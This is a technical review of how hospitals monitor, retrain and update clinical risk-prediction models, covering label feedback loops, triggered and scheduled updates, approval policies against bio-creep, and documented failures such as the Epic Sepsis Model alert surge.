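Feng and colleagues add that hospital quality improvement usually allows only minor variations on standard care. The ethical objection is weaker when nobody knows whether acting on the alerts helps, because withholding some would also test that. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* notes that a good AUROC doesn't show that acting on a model's outputs improves outcomes. Where a randomised trial isn't possible, it recommends target trial emulation, which means specifying the trial one would ideally run and reproducing it as closely as possible with existing records.

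A hospital can avoid withholding alerts by running a silent trial before release, in which the model makes predictions but nobody sees them. This gives a baseline that the alerts haven't influenced, but it can't show whether the model still fits the patients two years later.

Surrogate outcomes are easier to obtain. Feng and colleagues propose them for a different problem, the wait for labels. For example, a model of 30-day survival could be checked against survival at five days. Treatment has less time to change an early outcome, but antibiotics given within an hour of an alert can easily affect survival at five days. A blood sample taken before treatment avoids this problem, but its result is useful only while it predicts the later outcome well, and a new treatment or a new strain of infection could change that.

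The remaining option is to model the clinicians' decisions and correct for them. If doctors treat 90 of 100 high-risk patients, an analyst can count each of the ten untreated patients ten times. This doesn't require withholding alerts from any patient, but it assumes that the ten untreated patients resemble the 90 treated ones in every way that matters. The estimate also depends on only ten people, so if the true risk is 40%, the standard error is 15 percentage points.

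### Monitoring only untreated patients

A hospital could instead ignore treated patients and compare predictions with outcomes among the rest. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) examines when this works. The paper's main example is TREWS, an early-warning system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. TREWS alerts made doctors more likely to order antibiotics, so the patients who don't receive antibiotics are mostly those with low predicted risk.

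This makes overall measures misleading. Suppose the ward's doctors treat 90 of the 100 high-risk patients and none of the 900 low-risk ones. A change in the patient population then halves the high-risk group's untreated risk, from 40% to 20%. If nobody received the extra treatment, the error rate across all 1,000 patients would rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. The error rate among the 910 untreated patients rises only from 5.6% to 5.8%, because nearly all of them are low-risk.

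Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing patients with similar predictions, which for a risk model means monitoring the calibration curve. Among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40%, the event rate falls to 20%, just as it would in the whole group. They prove that an ordinary monitoring procedure remains valid for this comparison under either of two conditions:

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same prediction, the doctor's decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This fails if the doctor notices signs of illness that the model doesn't use. The analysis can also take account of other recorded factors that influence the decision.
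- **Time-constant selection bias.** The untreated patients may differ from the others, but always by the same amount. If doctors leave the healthier-looking patients untreated, the event rate among these might be 30% when the whole group's risk is 40%. If the group's risk falls to 20% and the untreated rate to 10%, the drop of 20 points is still correct.

Either condition can fail unnoticed. If doctors came to trust the model more and left only very frail patients untreated, the event rate among untreated patients could rise sharply even though neither the model nor the patient population had changed.

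Feng and colleagues also adapted CUSUM to this problem. The mix of untreated patients changes as doctors' habits and the model change, and the normal calibration curve isn't known exactly. Their chart compares each outcome with an estimate based only on earlier data and recalculates the alarm threshold as the mix changes. If the model is learning, the hospital must keep the data used to update it separate from the data used to monitor it.

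The method still needs some untreated high-risk patients. If doctors treated 99 of every 100 instead of 90, the ward would need ten times as long to collect the same number of untreated patients. A good model that doctors trust is therefore especially hard to monitor, and the simulations examined how excessive trust may delay detection. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, also applied the chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm for the locked model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. This result is encouraging for adaptive models, but it comes from one model and one fairly minor outcome.

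*Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices (2023)*, a case study, treats the choice between observational and interventional data as one of the main decisions in monitoring. Observational data are the most convenient but are prone to confounding, selection bias and missing values, and the algorithm itself may be a primary source of bias. A 2025 review in *NEJM AI* by Feng and colleagues covers the choice of monitoring criteria, data sources and statistical procedures. These choices depend on each other. For example, a hospital with only observational data has good reason to monitor calibration among untreated patients rather than the overall error rate.

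### How a failing model can look sound

Treatment can also hide a model's failure. Suppose the untreated risk of the 100 patients doubles from 40% to 80%, while the model still predicts 40%. If treatment prevents the same proportion of events as before, the records will contain 32 events. That is only 1.6 standard deviations below the expected 40, so the model looks much better calibrated than it did when its predictions of untreated risk were correct.

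Selective testing can also hide failure. Suppose 100 of the ward's patients have an infection, and doctors at first test only the patients the model flags. The model flags 60 of the infected patients and misses 40. A quarter of those missed later become ill enough to be tested, so the records contain 70 infections, and the model's sensitivity appears to be 86% when it is really 60%. If the model deteriorates and flags only 40 of the 100, and a quarter of the missed patients are again tested later, its recorded sensitivity is still 73%. If no missed infections were ever found, the recorded figure would be 100% however bad the model became.

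Predictive policing has a similar problem. Police find more crime where they look for it, and simulations described by Feng and colleagues showed that continually retraining a model on this observed crime can send police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

The prediction may also influence the people who assign labels. Diagnosing delirium, for instance, takes some judgement, and Feng and colleagues describe a model update for which the assessors had to work without seeing the algorithm's predictions. Diagnosis codes are vulnerable too. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to record sepsis in a doubtful case, and the hospital takes its labels from those codes, the alert counts as correct.

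In the worst case, a wrong prediction causes the outcome it predicted. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) discusses a patient whom a model wrongly expects to die. If the doctors believe the prediction and give palliative care instead of treatment, the patient may die, and the prediction will look correct in the records.

### Retraining on wrong predictions that came true

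Adam and colleagues simulated what happens when a hospital retrains a model on such records. They used data on 31,269 intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died, and a model that predicted deaths. When the model wrongly flagged a patient who had survived, the simulation changed the patient's label to "died" with a probability that represented the clinicians' trust in the model. They then updated the model on the altered labels and reset its threshold to keep the false-positive rate, measured on the collected data, at its original level.

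A simplified example shows why the threshold doesn't prevent the problem. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with proper treatment, and a model with a false-positive rate of 20% flags 180 of them. If doctors always follow the model, all 180 are recorded as deaths, leaving 720 recorded survivors. The hospital retrains the model and allows it to flag 20% of these survivors, or 144. If the new model would also flag the 180 whose labels changed, its true false-positive rate is 324/900, or 36%, and the next round of retraining starts from that higher rate.

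A regularly updated model did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and then locked when the labels were unaltered, but did worse when the labels were altered and fully trusted. In a test with logistic regression, the AUROC stayed stable while the false-positive rate kept rising, because the model still ranked patients in about the same order but flagged more and more of them.

The way the model was updated also affected how quickly false positives rose. Small updates using only the newest data led to the fastest rise. Refitting to the past year's data was nearly as harmful, although earlier research on the same hospital had found yearly refitting the best way to adapt to a new records system. Refitting to all the data, including the original training set, slowed the rise because many of the labels were still correct.

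Full trust is an extreme assumption, and Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case. In the simplified example, recorded mortality would jump from 10% to 28%, which no hospital would overlook. Lower trust slowed the feedback loop considerably but would also make it harder to detect. Adam and colleagues suggest testing whether the model's true-positive rate rises after deployment, because a sudden improvement may mean that the predictions are shaping the labels.

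Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, examined which design choices make the loop worse. They mostly assumed that every false positive changed a label. They compared networks of different sizes on the intensive-care data and two other datasets. At an initial false-positive rate of 10%, size made no clear difference. At 20%, the largest networks deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, because they could fit the false labels more closely. Standard techniques to prevent overfitting reduced the damage substantially. Frequent updates did extra harm when the model used a sliding window of data, but not when it kept all its old data.

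In the simulation, a model with a false-positive rate of 20%, half of whose errors people corrected at random, degraded considerably less than a model with a rate of 10% whose errors all became labels. Both started with about the same number of false labels, but the second model's stricter threshold removed only borderline errors, while the random corrections also removed errors the model had made confidently. The simulation assumed that people could recognise these errors. Clinicians who tend to agree with a confident model would correct fewer of the errors that matter most.

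On credit-risk data, none of the three methods tested for finding the false labels afterwards did better than chance. On the intensive-care data, the most effective remedy was to discard the records of every patient the model had flagged.

### Retraining on events that treatment prevented

Adam and colleagues deliberately left out correct predictions that lead to successful treatment. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated such cases using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. A prevented death leaves a record of a patient who looked very ill and survived, and a model retrained on such records underestimates the danger of the warning signs. Vaid and colleagues varied the effective intervention rate, the share of correctly flagged patients for whom the alert prevented the outcome. They also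 assumed that 1% of patients correctly classified as safe would suffer the outcome through neglect.

They simulated three situations:

| Situation | What the simulation did | Result in the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Divided the data into ten periods and retrained a mortality model after each | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining |
| A later model | Trained a mortality model after a kidney-injury model had been in use | Specificity was 8% to 15% lower |
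| Two models at once | Let action on one model's prediction invalidate the other's | Effective accuracy fell by 1% to 28% |

The figures come from the *Annals of Internal Medicine* version of *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models (2023)*. The percentages are relative. In the first two situations, the threshold was set to catch 90% of deaths, so lower specificity means more false alarms.

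In the second situation, using one model can make a later model worse by changing the data it is trained on. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When using the kidney model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the data. The new mortality model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

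Chance may account for part of the largest single drop in the preprint, where one retraining at an effective intervention rate of only 5% reduced specificity from 44% to 27%. If 10% of patients die, this rate changes just four or five labels per 1,000 patients, and the assumed neglect changes about as many. Vaid and colleagues also report large fluctuations between periods. The average specificity over all the retrainings is better evidence, and it fell from 60% without any intervention to 48% at a rate of 5% and 41% at a rate of 50%.

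### Evidence from a hospital

These simulations relied on an assumed rate at which alerts change outcomes. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that rate for CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to choose realistic settings for a retraining simulation.

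An effective intervention rate of 10% best matched the observed results. At CHARTwatch's settings, contaminated labels reduced the AUROC by less than 2% at any one retraining, although the losses added up. This is much milder than the worst results from Vaid and colleagues, and suggests that a single retraining may do little harm. But the earlier simulations showed that false positives can rise a lot while the AUROC stays stable. The estimate also rests on 100 alerts and on judgements about what would have happened without them. The study is at most a partial replication, because the retraining was simulated and the lead researcher of the two earlier feedback studies was a co-author.

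Colacci and colleagues found that removing potentially contaminated outcomes before retraining may help. They removed patients who had an alert but no event, because the alert might have prevented one. This can introduce another bias. In the example of 100 patients with a 40% risk, it would remove the 84 who stayed well and keep the 16 who deteriorated, so every such patient in the new data would have deteriorated. Plenty of older data would dilute the error. Discarding all flagged patients, as Adam and colleagues did, avoids this bias but leaves almost no new data on the patients most likely to need treatment, so retraining wouldn't correct the model if their risk changed.

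With better records, hospitals could be more selective about which patients' data they remove from training. Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to track when and how clinicians act on predictions, because otherwise the data from every patient with a positive prediction may become unusable for training. Even if hospitals know that a doctor acted, they can't tell from that what the doctor would have done without the model. Adam and colleagues warn that asking afterwards is unreliable, since the prediction may already have influenced the answer. They suggest recording the clinician's opinion immediately before and after the prediction appears, but only for a random fraction of patients, to avoid disrupting the ward.

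## What happens when an alarm triggers an automatic update?

On the hypothetical ward, each day at the doubled error rate adds ten extra errors. If a committee takes a month to respond to an alarm, about 300 more accumulate, as many as during the wait for labels. An automatic update could eliminate most of that delay, even across dozens of models that a hospital lacks the staff to watch one by one. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) argues that monitoring that triggers updates can handle unplanned shifts, whether abrupt or gradual, and frees data scientists to work on the models that an update fails to repair. The usual alternative has been to wait for users to complain.

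However, an update can only learn from patients whose outcomes are known. The ward's alarm comes about 31 days after the change, when labels have arrived for roughly one day of patients from the new environment. A model retrained then on the latest 60 days of labelled records would learn almost entirely from the old environment. The ward can wait for more labels, or it can make a smaller update to the model that needs fewer labels.

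### From recalibration to retraining

The two smallest changes leave the model alone and correct its predictions with a formula:

log-odds of new prediction = a + b × log-odds of old prediction

**Intercept recalibration** keeps b at 1 and estimates only a, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. In the earlier example, a new drug halved the risk in three groups of patients with predicted risks of 4%, 10% and 30%. Setting a to −0.84 multiplies the odds by 0.43 and lowers the expected number of events from 44 to the observed 22. The new predictions are 1.8%, 4.6% and 15.6%, close to the true risks of 2%, 5% and 15%. Three days of data from the ward, or 300 patients, are enough to estimate a with a standard error of about 0.23.

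**Slope recalibration** also estimates b, which corrects predictions that are too extreme. Suppose a model predicts 90% for half its patients and 10% for the rest, but the true rates are 75% and 25%. The average prediction is already right, so changing the intercept can't help. A slope of 0.5 corrects both groups exactly. If b is positive, neither kind of recalibration changes the order of the patients, so neither can improve discrimination.

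**Revising coefficients** changes the weight of individual inputs. A hospital that adopts high-sensitivity troponin tests could reduce the weight of a positive result and leave the weight of age unchanged. This can improve how the model ranks patients, but it takes more data.

**Full retraining** estimates every parameter again, but neural networks also allow intermediate updates. In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) froze a network's 187,278 parameters and trained 2,670 additional ones that adjust its output. They applied this in manufacturing, where the model has to keep matching a machine.

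### Triggered updates in seven Toronto hospitals

The most direct clinical test of triggered updating is a simulation on past records. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, used data on 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. The network was trained on records up to 2018 and tested on the later ones.

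The detector needs no labels. It compares the model's outputs for old and new patients using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the combination that did best on artificial shifts. To follow changes over time, Subasri and colleagues ran it every day on the latest 14 days of data. They chose 14 days because the average stay was just under two weeks.

The detection method flagged patients from nursing homes and younger patients, but found no difference between the sexes. Moving a model from community to academic hospitals produced a shift, but moving one the other way did not. There was no detectable shift over the pandemic as a whole, but the 14-day window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

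Two hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests in February 2015, but the detector flagged nothing. At another hospital, it flagged changes in how often doctors ordered tests for BNP (used to help diagnose heart failure) and D-dimer (used to help diagnose blood clots). One change came around 2015 and the other around 2018, though the paper is inconsistent about which was which. This kind of detector should detect a change in how often doctors order a test more easily than a change in what a result means. The troponin upgrade may also have mattered little for predicting deaths. The two flagged changes coincided with worse predictions for some patients, including those with respiratory disease, for whom the AUROC fell by 0.12.

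Subasri and colleagues then let the detector trigger updates between March 2019 and August 2020. They report that this worked better than updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days, and that it outperformed a locked model during the pandemic by 0.44 in AUROC, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

That figure is very hard to believe. The model's AUROC on the test data was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnostic groups that the paper lists. Adding 0.44 to the lowest of these gives 1.19, which is above the maximum of 1. A gain of 0.44 is possible only if the locked model had fallen to 0.56 or below, which is close to random ranking. An overall AUROC can differ from those of its subgroups, but nothing else in the paper suggests such a large drop. One possible explanation is a misplaced decimal point, since 0.044 would be an ordinary result. The update may well have improved performance, but the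 reported size of the gain is unusable as evidence.

The comparison with fixed schedules also has problems. The triggered method did best with a p-value threshold of 0.01, 1,000 encounters per test, and updates every 120 days using the previous 60 days of data. Subasri and colleagues appear to have chosen these settings on the same 18 months they used for the evaluation, which favours the method with more settings to tune. If the best triggered version updated only every 120 days, part of its advantage over schedules of 60 days or less may have come from updating less often. A fair test would choose the settings on earlier data and include a 120-day schedule.

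### Retraining on a schedule

A hospital could also skip the detector and retrain on a regular schedule. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated this with 409,307 visits to the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. The model estimates at triage whether a child will be admitted. The sum of a day's predictions is a forecast of the beds needed, and the bed error is the absolute difference between this forecast and actual admissions, which averaged about 38 a day. The simulation compared nine retraining schedules with a locked model over five years. The table shows seven of these ten options.

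| Retraining | Average AUROC | Average bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

The locked model's bed error rose from 2.73 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, mainly because it increasingly underestimated admissions from 2022 on. With weekly retraining, the error in 2024 was about 1.8. Someone monitoring the AUROC would have had much less warning. Retraining every three years produced the same average AUROC as retraining weekly, but more than twice the bed error.

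Williams and colleagues conclude that monthly retraining is as good as weekly. They found no significant difference, which is weaker than showing equivalence, but the gap of 0.16 beds is small. A full retraining took about five minutes on their hardware, so computing time hardly affects the choice.

The absolute bed errors look too small, though. With 187 visits a day and a reported Brier score of 0.113 (the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome), even a perfectly calibrated forecast should miss by about 3.7 beds a day by chance alone, if admissions are independent. An average of 2.57 would make sense if overestimates and underestimates within a week partly cancelled out before the errors were averaged. The comparison between schedules is more trustworthy than the individual figures.

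The setting also favoured retraining. The hospital learns within hours whether it has admitted a child, and the forecast is meant for bed managers rather than for decisions about individual patients, so it should have little influence on its own labels. Williams and colleagues didn't test triggered retraining, but they suggest that future work could retrain whenever the bed error crosses a threshold, perhaps with monthly retraining as a minimum. Timing may matter as well as frequency, since the three-month schedule oddly did worse than the six-month one and had a far more variable error.

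### Catastrophic forgetting

When a neural network trains on new data, it can lose what it learned from the old data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The network uses the same parameters for all kinds of patients, so changes that suit the new ones can make predictions worse for others. Subasri and colleagues found that training for longer at each update led to forgetting and overfitting. In a separate experiment, the more data from community hospitals they used to adjust a model, the worse it did at academic hospitals.

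An update triggered by an influenza wave could have the same effect. The model would fit the winter's patients, and a test on recent patients would confirm the improvement. The loss would appear only in spring, when the ward fills with patients the model no longer predicts well. Keeping old records in the training data reduces the risk, and so does freezing most of the network, as Chen and colleagues did. But a hospital that has changed its treatment wants some of the old patterns removed from the model. No general setting can keep only the patterns that will return, because which ones return depends on why the data changed.

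### A run of acceptable updates

Successive updates can also make a model worse even if each one passes a test. Drug regulators know this problem, called "bio-creep", from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the last, small losses add up. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) shows that bio-creep also affects updated models.

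Under one definition, an update is acceptable if it improves either sensitivity or specificity and lowers neither by more than five percentage points. Suppose the first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the second does the reverse. Both are acceptable, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. After ten updates that alternate in this way, the model has lost more than six points on each measure.

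In simulations with proposals of this kind, sensitivity fell from 0.79 to 0.72 under a policy of testing each proposal against the latest approved version, and specificity fell by almost as much. On the ward, the drop in sensitivity would mean missing about seven more of every 100 patients who deteriorate.

Comparing every proposal with the original model prevents this decline, but a proposed model could still lose much of the progress made since the original and pass. The original had a sensitivity of 0.70. When the proposed models first improved and then alternately worsened and improved, this policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.75, while stricter policies reached 0.80.

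Feng and colleagues therefore require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals within a window of time, here to 0.2 over 15 rounds. If the policy divides this allowance equally, it tests each proposal at a significance level of about 1.3% instead of the usual 5%. This strict policy kept sensitivity at 0.78 when the proposals gradually worsened, but it also slowed progress when they were good. When every proposal was a real improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 0.75 under the strict policy, 0.77 when updates were compared only with the latest version, and 0.79 when every update was approved.

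These guarantees assume that the ranking of the models stays roughly constant. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking change over time, the strict policy approved models that looked better only temporarily, and average sensitivity was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise notes that online testing procedures in general control the error rate only if all the data come from one distribution. This condition is doubtful when an alarm triggers the update, because the alarm is evidence that the distribution has changed.

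### When the new data are wrong

So far the labels have been correct. In the drug example, recorded events fell from 44 to 22 because the drug worked. Suppose instead that there is no new drug and a faulty interface loses half of all events before they reach the database. The three groups again have 2, 5 and 15 recorded events, so the same alarm triggers and the same recalibration lowers the top group's predicted risk from 30% to 15.6%.

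This correction is right in the case of the drug. In the case of the faulty interface, the top group's true risk is still 30%, and a hospital that treats patients above 20% risk stops treating them. Both cases produce identical records, so any automatic rule that uses only these records must respond to both the same way.

Testing the update before release doesn't catch the problem if the test uses the recorded outcomes. In the top group, recalibration lowers the average squared error on those outcomes from 0.150 to 0.128, so the update passes, but it raises the error on the true outcomes from 0.210 to 0.231. After the update, every measure based on the faulty labels looks healthy and the alarm stops, which hides the data fault. Feedback from treated patients can corrupt labels in a similar way, without any technical fault.

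Faulty inputs cause a different problem. If a ward's blood-pressure monitors begin to read ten points too low, an updated model learns that low readings are less serious than before. Its predictions may be accurate, but the update hasn't prompted anyone to check the monitors, and doctors and nurses still rely on them. Once an engineer repairs the monitors, the model errs in the opposite direction and underestimates the danger of low blood pressure.

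Only further information can separate these cases. An automatic check could compare the number of deaths in the label database with the hospital's own register every week, and block updates when the two numbers differ. A check of prescribing records could detect whether a new drug had come into use. These checks take little effort and need no clinician, but they cover only the faults someone anticipated.

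### Testing an update before release

If its labels are reliable, a hospital can at least check that an update is better than the model it replaces. Chen and colleagues keep two copies of the model, one live and one idle. When the detector raises an alarm, the live copy stays in use while the idle copy trains on a batch of new data. Both then predict on a second batch that neither has seen. The idle copy takes over only if its loss is significantly lower in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The test resamples short blocks of consecutive observations, because neighbouring errors in a stream tend to be related.

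The comparison is paired: both models predict the same cases, which makes it much more sensitive. Suppose the ward tests an update on 500 patients, and the old model makes 100 errors and the new one 80. With separate groups of patients, this difference would be only about 1.6 standard deviations. But if, on the same patients, the new model corrects 40 of the old model's errors and introduces 20 of its own, only these 60 patients matter for the comparison, and the difference becomes 2.6 standard deviations.

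If an update fails in Chen and colleagues' framework, the system collects more data and tries again. After three consecutive failures, it can stop and request human help. With three attempts at the 5% level, an update that is no better than the old model has up to a 14% chance of passing at least once, so the test needs to account for repeated attempts here too. In their simulations of metal printing, the framework improved prediction and control compared with the alternatives they tried, but it responded more slowly.

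On the ward, late labels would increase the number of errors made while an update is tested. Suppose the hospital retrains the model on the first ten days of patients after the change, whose labels are complete by day 40. It could test the update on the next five days of patients, whose labels arrive by day 45. It could instead use **shadow running**, in which the new model scores current patients but nobody sees its predictions. If shadow running lasted five days from day 41, the labels would not be complete until day 75. If the update is good, the extra month would lead to about 300 avoidable errors. However, shadow running shows whether the new model works with live data feeds, which a test on stored records may not.

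Neither test detects forgetting unless it also includes patients from earlier seasons. To prevent bio-creep, the hospital has to compare the update with earlier versions as well as the current one.

Some bad updates will still get through, so hospitals need to be able to return to an earlier version of the model. This **rollback** is quick if they have kept the old model and it still accepts the current data. It works well when the update itself was the mistake, or when an old pattern returns. But if the environment has changed for good, rollback restores the model that caused the first alarm. A monitor that relies on the same faulty labels as the update would also never trigger a rollback.

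### Choosing among responses

Some alarms require no update. Prinster and colleagues proposed in 2025 using weighted conformal martingales to make the monitor itself tolerate mild shifts. An ordinary conformal martingale gives every earlier observation the same weight when it ranks a new one. The weighted version gives more weight to earlier patients of the kinds that have become more common. If the share of elderly patients doubles from 20% to 40%, each earlier elderly patient counts twice as much as before and each younger one three-quarters as much. Such a change in the mix then causes no alarm, but a change in outcomes for a given kind of patient still does. The monitor should also detect a severe shift, with patients unlike any seen before, because there are no similar earlier patients to give more weight to.

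When action is needed, the controller in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) picks from a list of responses with fixed costs. Recalibration costs 0.2 units, adapting the model to unlabelled data 1, rollback 1.5 and retraining 12. Each label costs 0.05, and passing selected cases to a fallback such as human review costs 0.3. The controller also has a limited budget for labels and must wait a set time between retrainings.

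Detectors compare inputs, confidence and calibration with a reference period to estimate the probability of each type of shift. Separately, the controller obtains labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate, designed to stay valid however often the controller checks. If the bound is below a limit, the controller chooses a response that uses few resources and suits the likely type of shift. Otherwise, it passes cases to the fallback and schedules a rollback or retraining.

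Lamaakal and colleagues tested this on three simulated streams with delayed labels and an error limit of 20%. One used images of lymph-node tissue from a succession of hospitals:

| Method | Total cost | Safety violations | Recovery time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Controller without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
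| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The bound seems to account for much of the benefit, since the controller without it had seven violations. On the other two streams, the full controller had one violation on one and none on the other. Raising an alarm without acting on it used the fewest resources on all three streams but was by far the least safe option.

The bound would need many labels on the ward. At the normal error rate of 10%, a standard bound for a single check is about 27% with 50 labels and falls to 20% only with about 150. A bound that has to hold for repeated checks needs more. With too few labels, the controller would pass cases to staff when nothing was wrong. The bound would also describe the model's error rate a month ago, because labels take 30 days to arrive.

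The ranking of the methods also depends on the assumed costs, which make retraining 40 times as costly as passing cases to a fallback. In Perth, retraining took five minutes, while on a busy ward the fallback would be a doctor's time. A hospital that set its own costs might therefore get a controller that behaved quite differently.

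## How do failures of deployed models come to light in hospitals?

In the failures that hospitals have documented, annoyed staff usually gave the first warning, whereas automatic updates depend on a detector to give it. Some failures went on for years without any warning. Few of these cases involve machine learning. The most detailed records concern simple rule-based alerts, such as reminders to order a blood test, but these alerts rely on the same changing codes, databases and working habits as a risk model does.

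### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic's hospital record software, scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff to high scores. In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan reported that it was producing too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the nurses' reports with the number of alerts at four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of their first COVID-19 case.

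| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day. The share generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied more at smaller ones.

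The nurses were right about the number of alerts, but this doesn't show that the model had become less accurate, which Wong and colleagues did not measure. They note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for people who were dangerously ill. Even a correct alert can waste a nurse's time if the hospital's response to it is designed for bacterial sepsis. The pause relieved an overloaded staff, but nobody knows whether the model was failing.

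A simple control chart might have raised the alarm sooner. In the nine weeks ending with the week of the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. The following week it was 10.6%, more than three standard deviations above average, although the number of alerts was still normal. That was at least a week before Michigan paused its alerts. But these figures combine 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's numbers would be noisier.

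The pandemic didn't cause a surge in alerts everywhere. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on records up to 2021. They found no surge in alerts and no significant change in the AUROC. The calibration of the sepsis and delirium models did shift, and staff would have had little chance of noticing this from the alerts. However, the shift made no significant difference to net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against unnecessary ones, so it may have been harmless.

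### Alerts that stopped

Staff are less likely to report a missing alert than an unnecessary one, because the missing alert doesn't interrupt them. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two of which suppressed alerts.

The first fault affected a reminder to test thyroid function every year in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that commonly causes an underactive thyroid. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder's rule. Existing patients kept the old code and still triggered the reminder. New patients weren't due a test for a year, so the fault had no effect at first. After that, reminders slowly became rarer as new patients replaced old ones. One of the researchers discovered the fault by accident in February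 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a software demonstration.

The team then plotted the history of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake, without specifying which values should match, so no child met them. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing, and the reminders for children aged one, three and four still worked. Someone later removed the conditions but, as before, left no note in the change log. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

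The other two faults produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed suggestions for mammograms and Pap smears. In the other case, a server restart caused a drug database to identify no drugs as antiplatelets, so the system recommended antiplatelets for heart patients who were already taking them.

| Alert | Estimated effect | How the fault came to light |
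|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | 9,774 alerts missing | By accident, after more than three years |
| Lead test at age two | 176,708 alerts missing over 850 days | Researchers' graph, after alerts had resumed |
| All reminders after the upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users complained immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs | 69,592 extra alerts over 19 days | Users complained almost immediately |

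The number of patients affected is much smaller than the number of alerts, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. Complaints also didn't always lead to a quick repair, and the teams responsible needed several weeks to trace and fix the antiplatelet fault. Such failures still count as silent because software developers and the people in charge of patient safety mostly didn't know about them. Users often did, which surprised Wright and colleagues.

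Individual doctors can't easily notice a missing alert. A doctor who normally sees the lead reminder once a week on average has a 5% chance of seeing none for three weeks even when the reminder is working. A gap that long is therefore only moderate evidence of a fault, and few doctors keep count. But about 208 reminders a day were missing across the hospital, so a daily count would have made the failure obvious almost immediately.

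### Searching the records for faults

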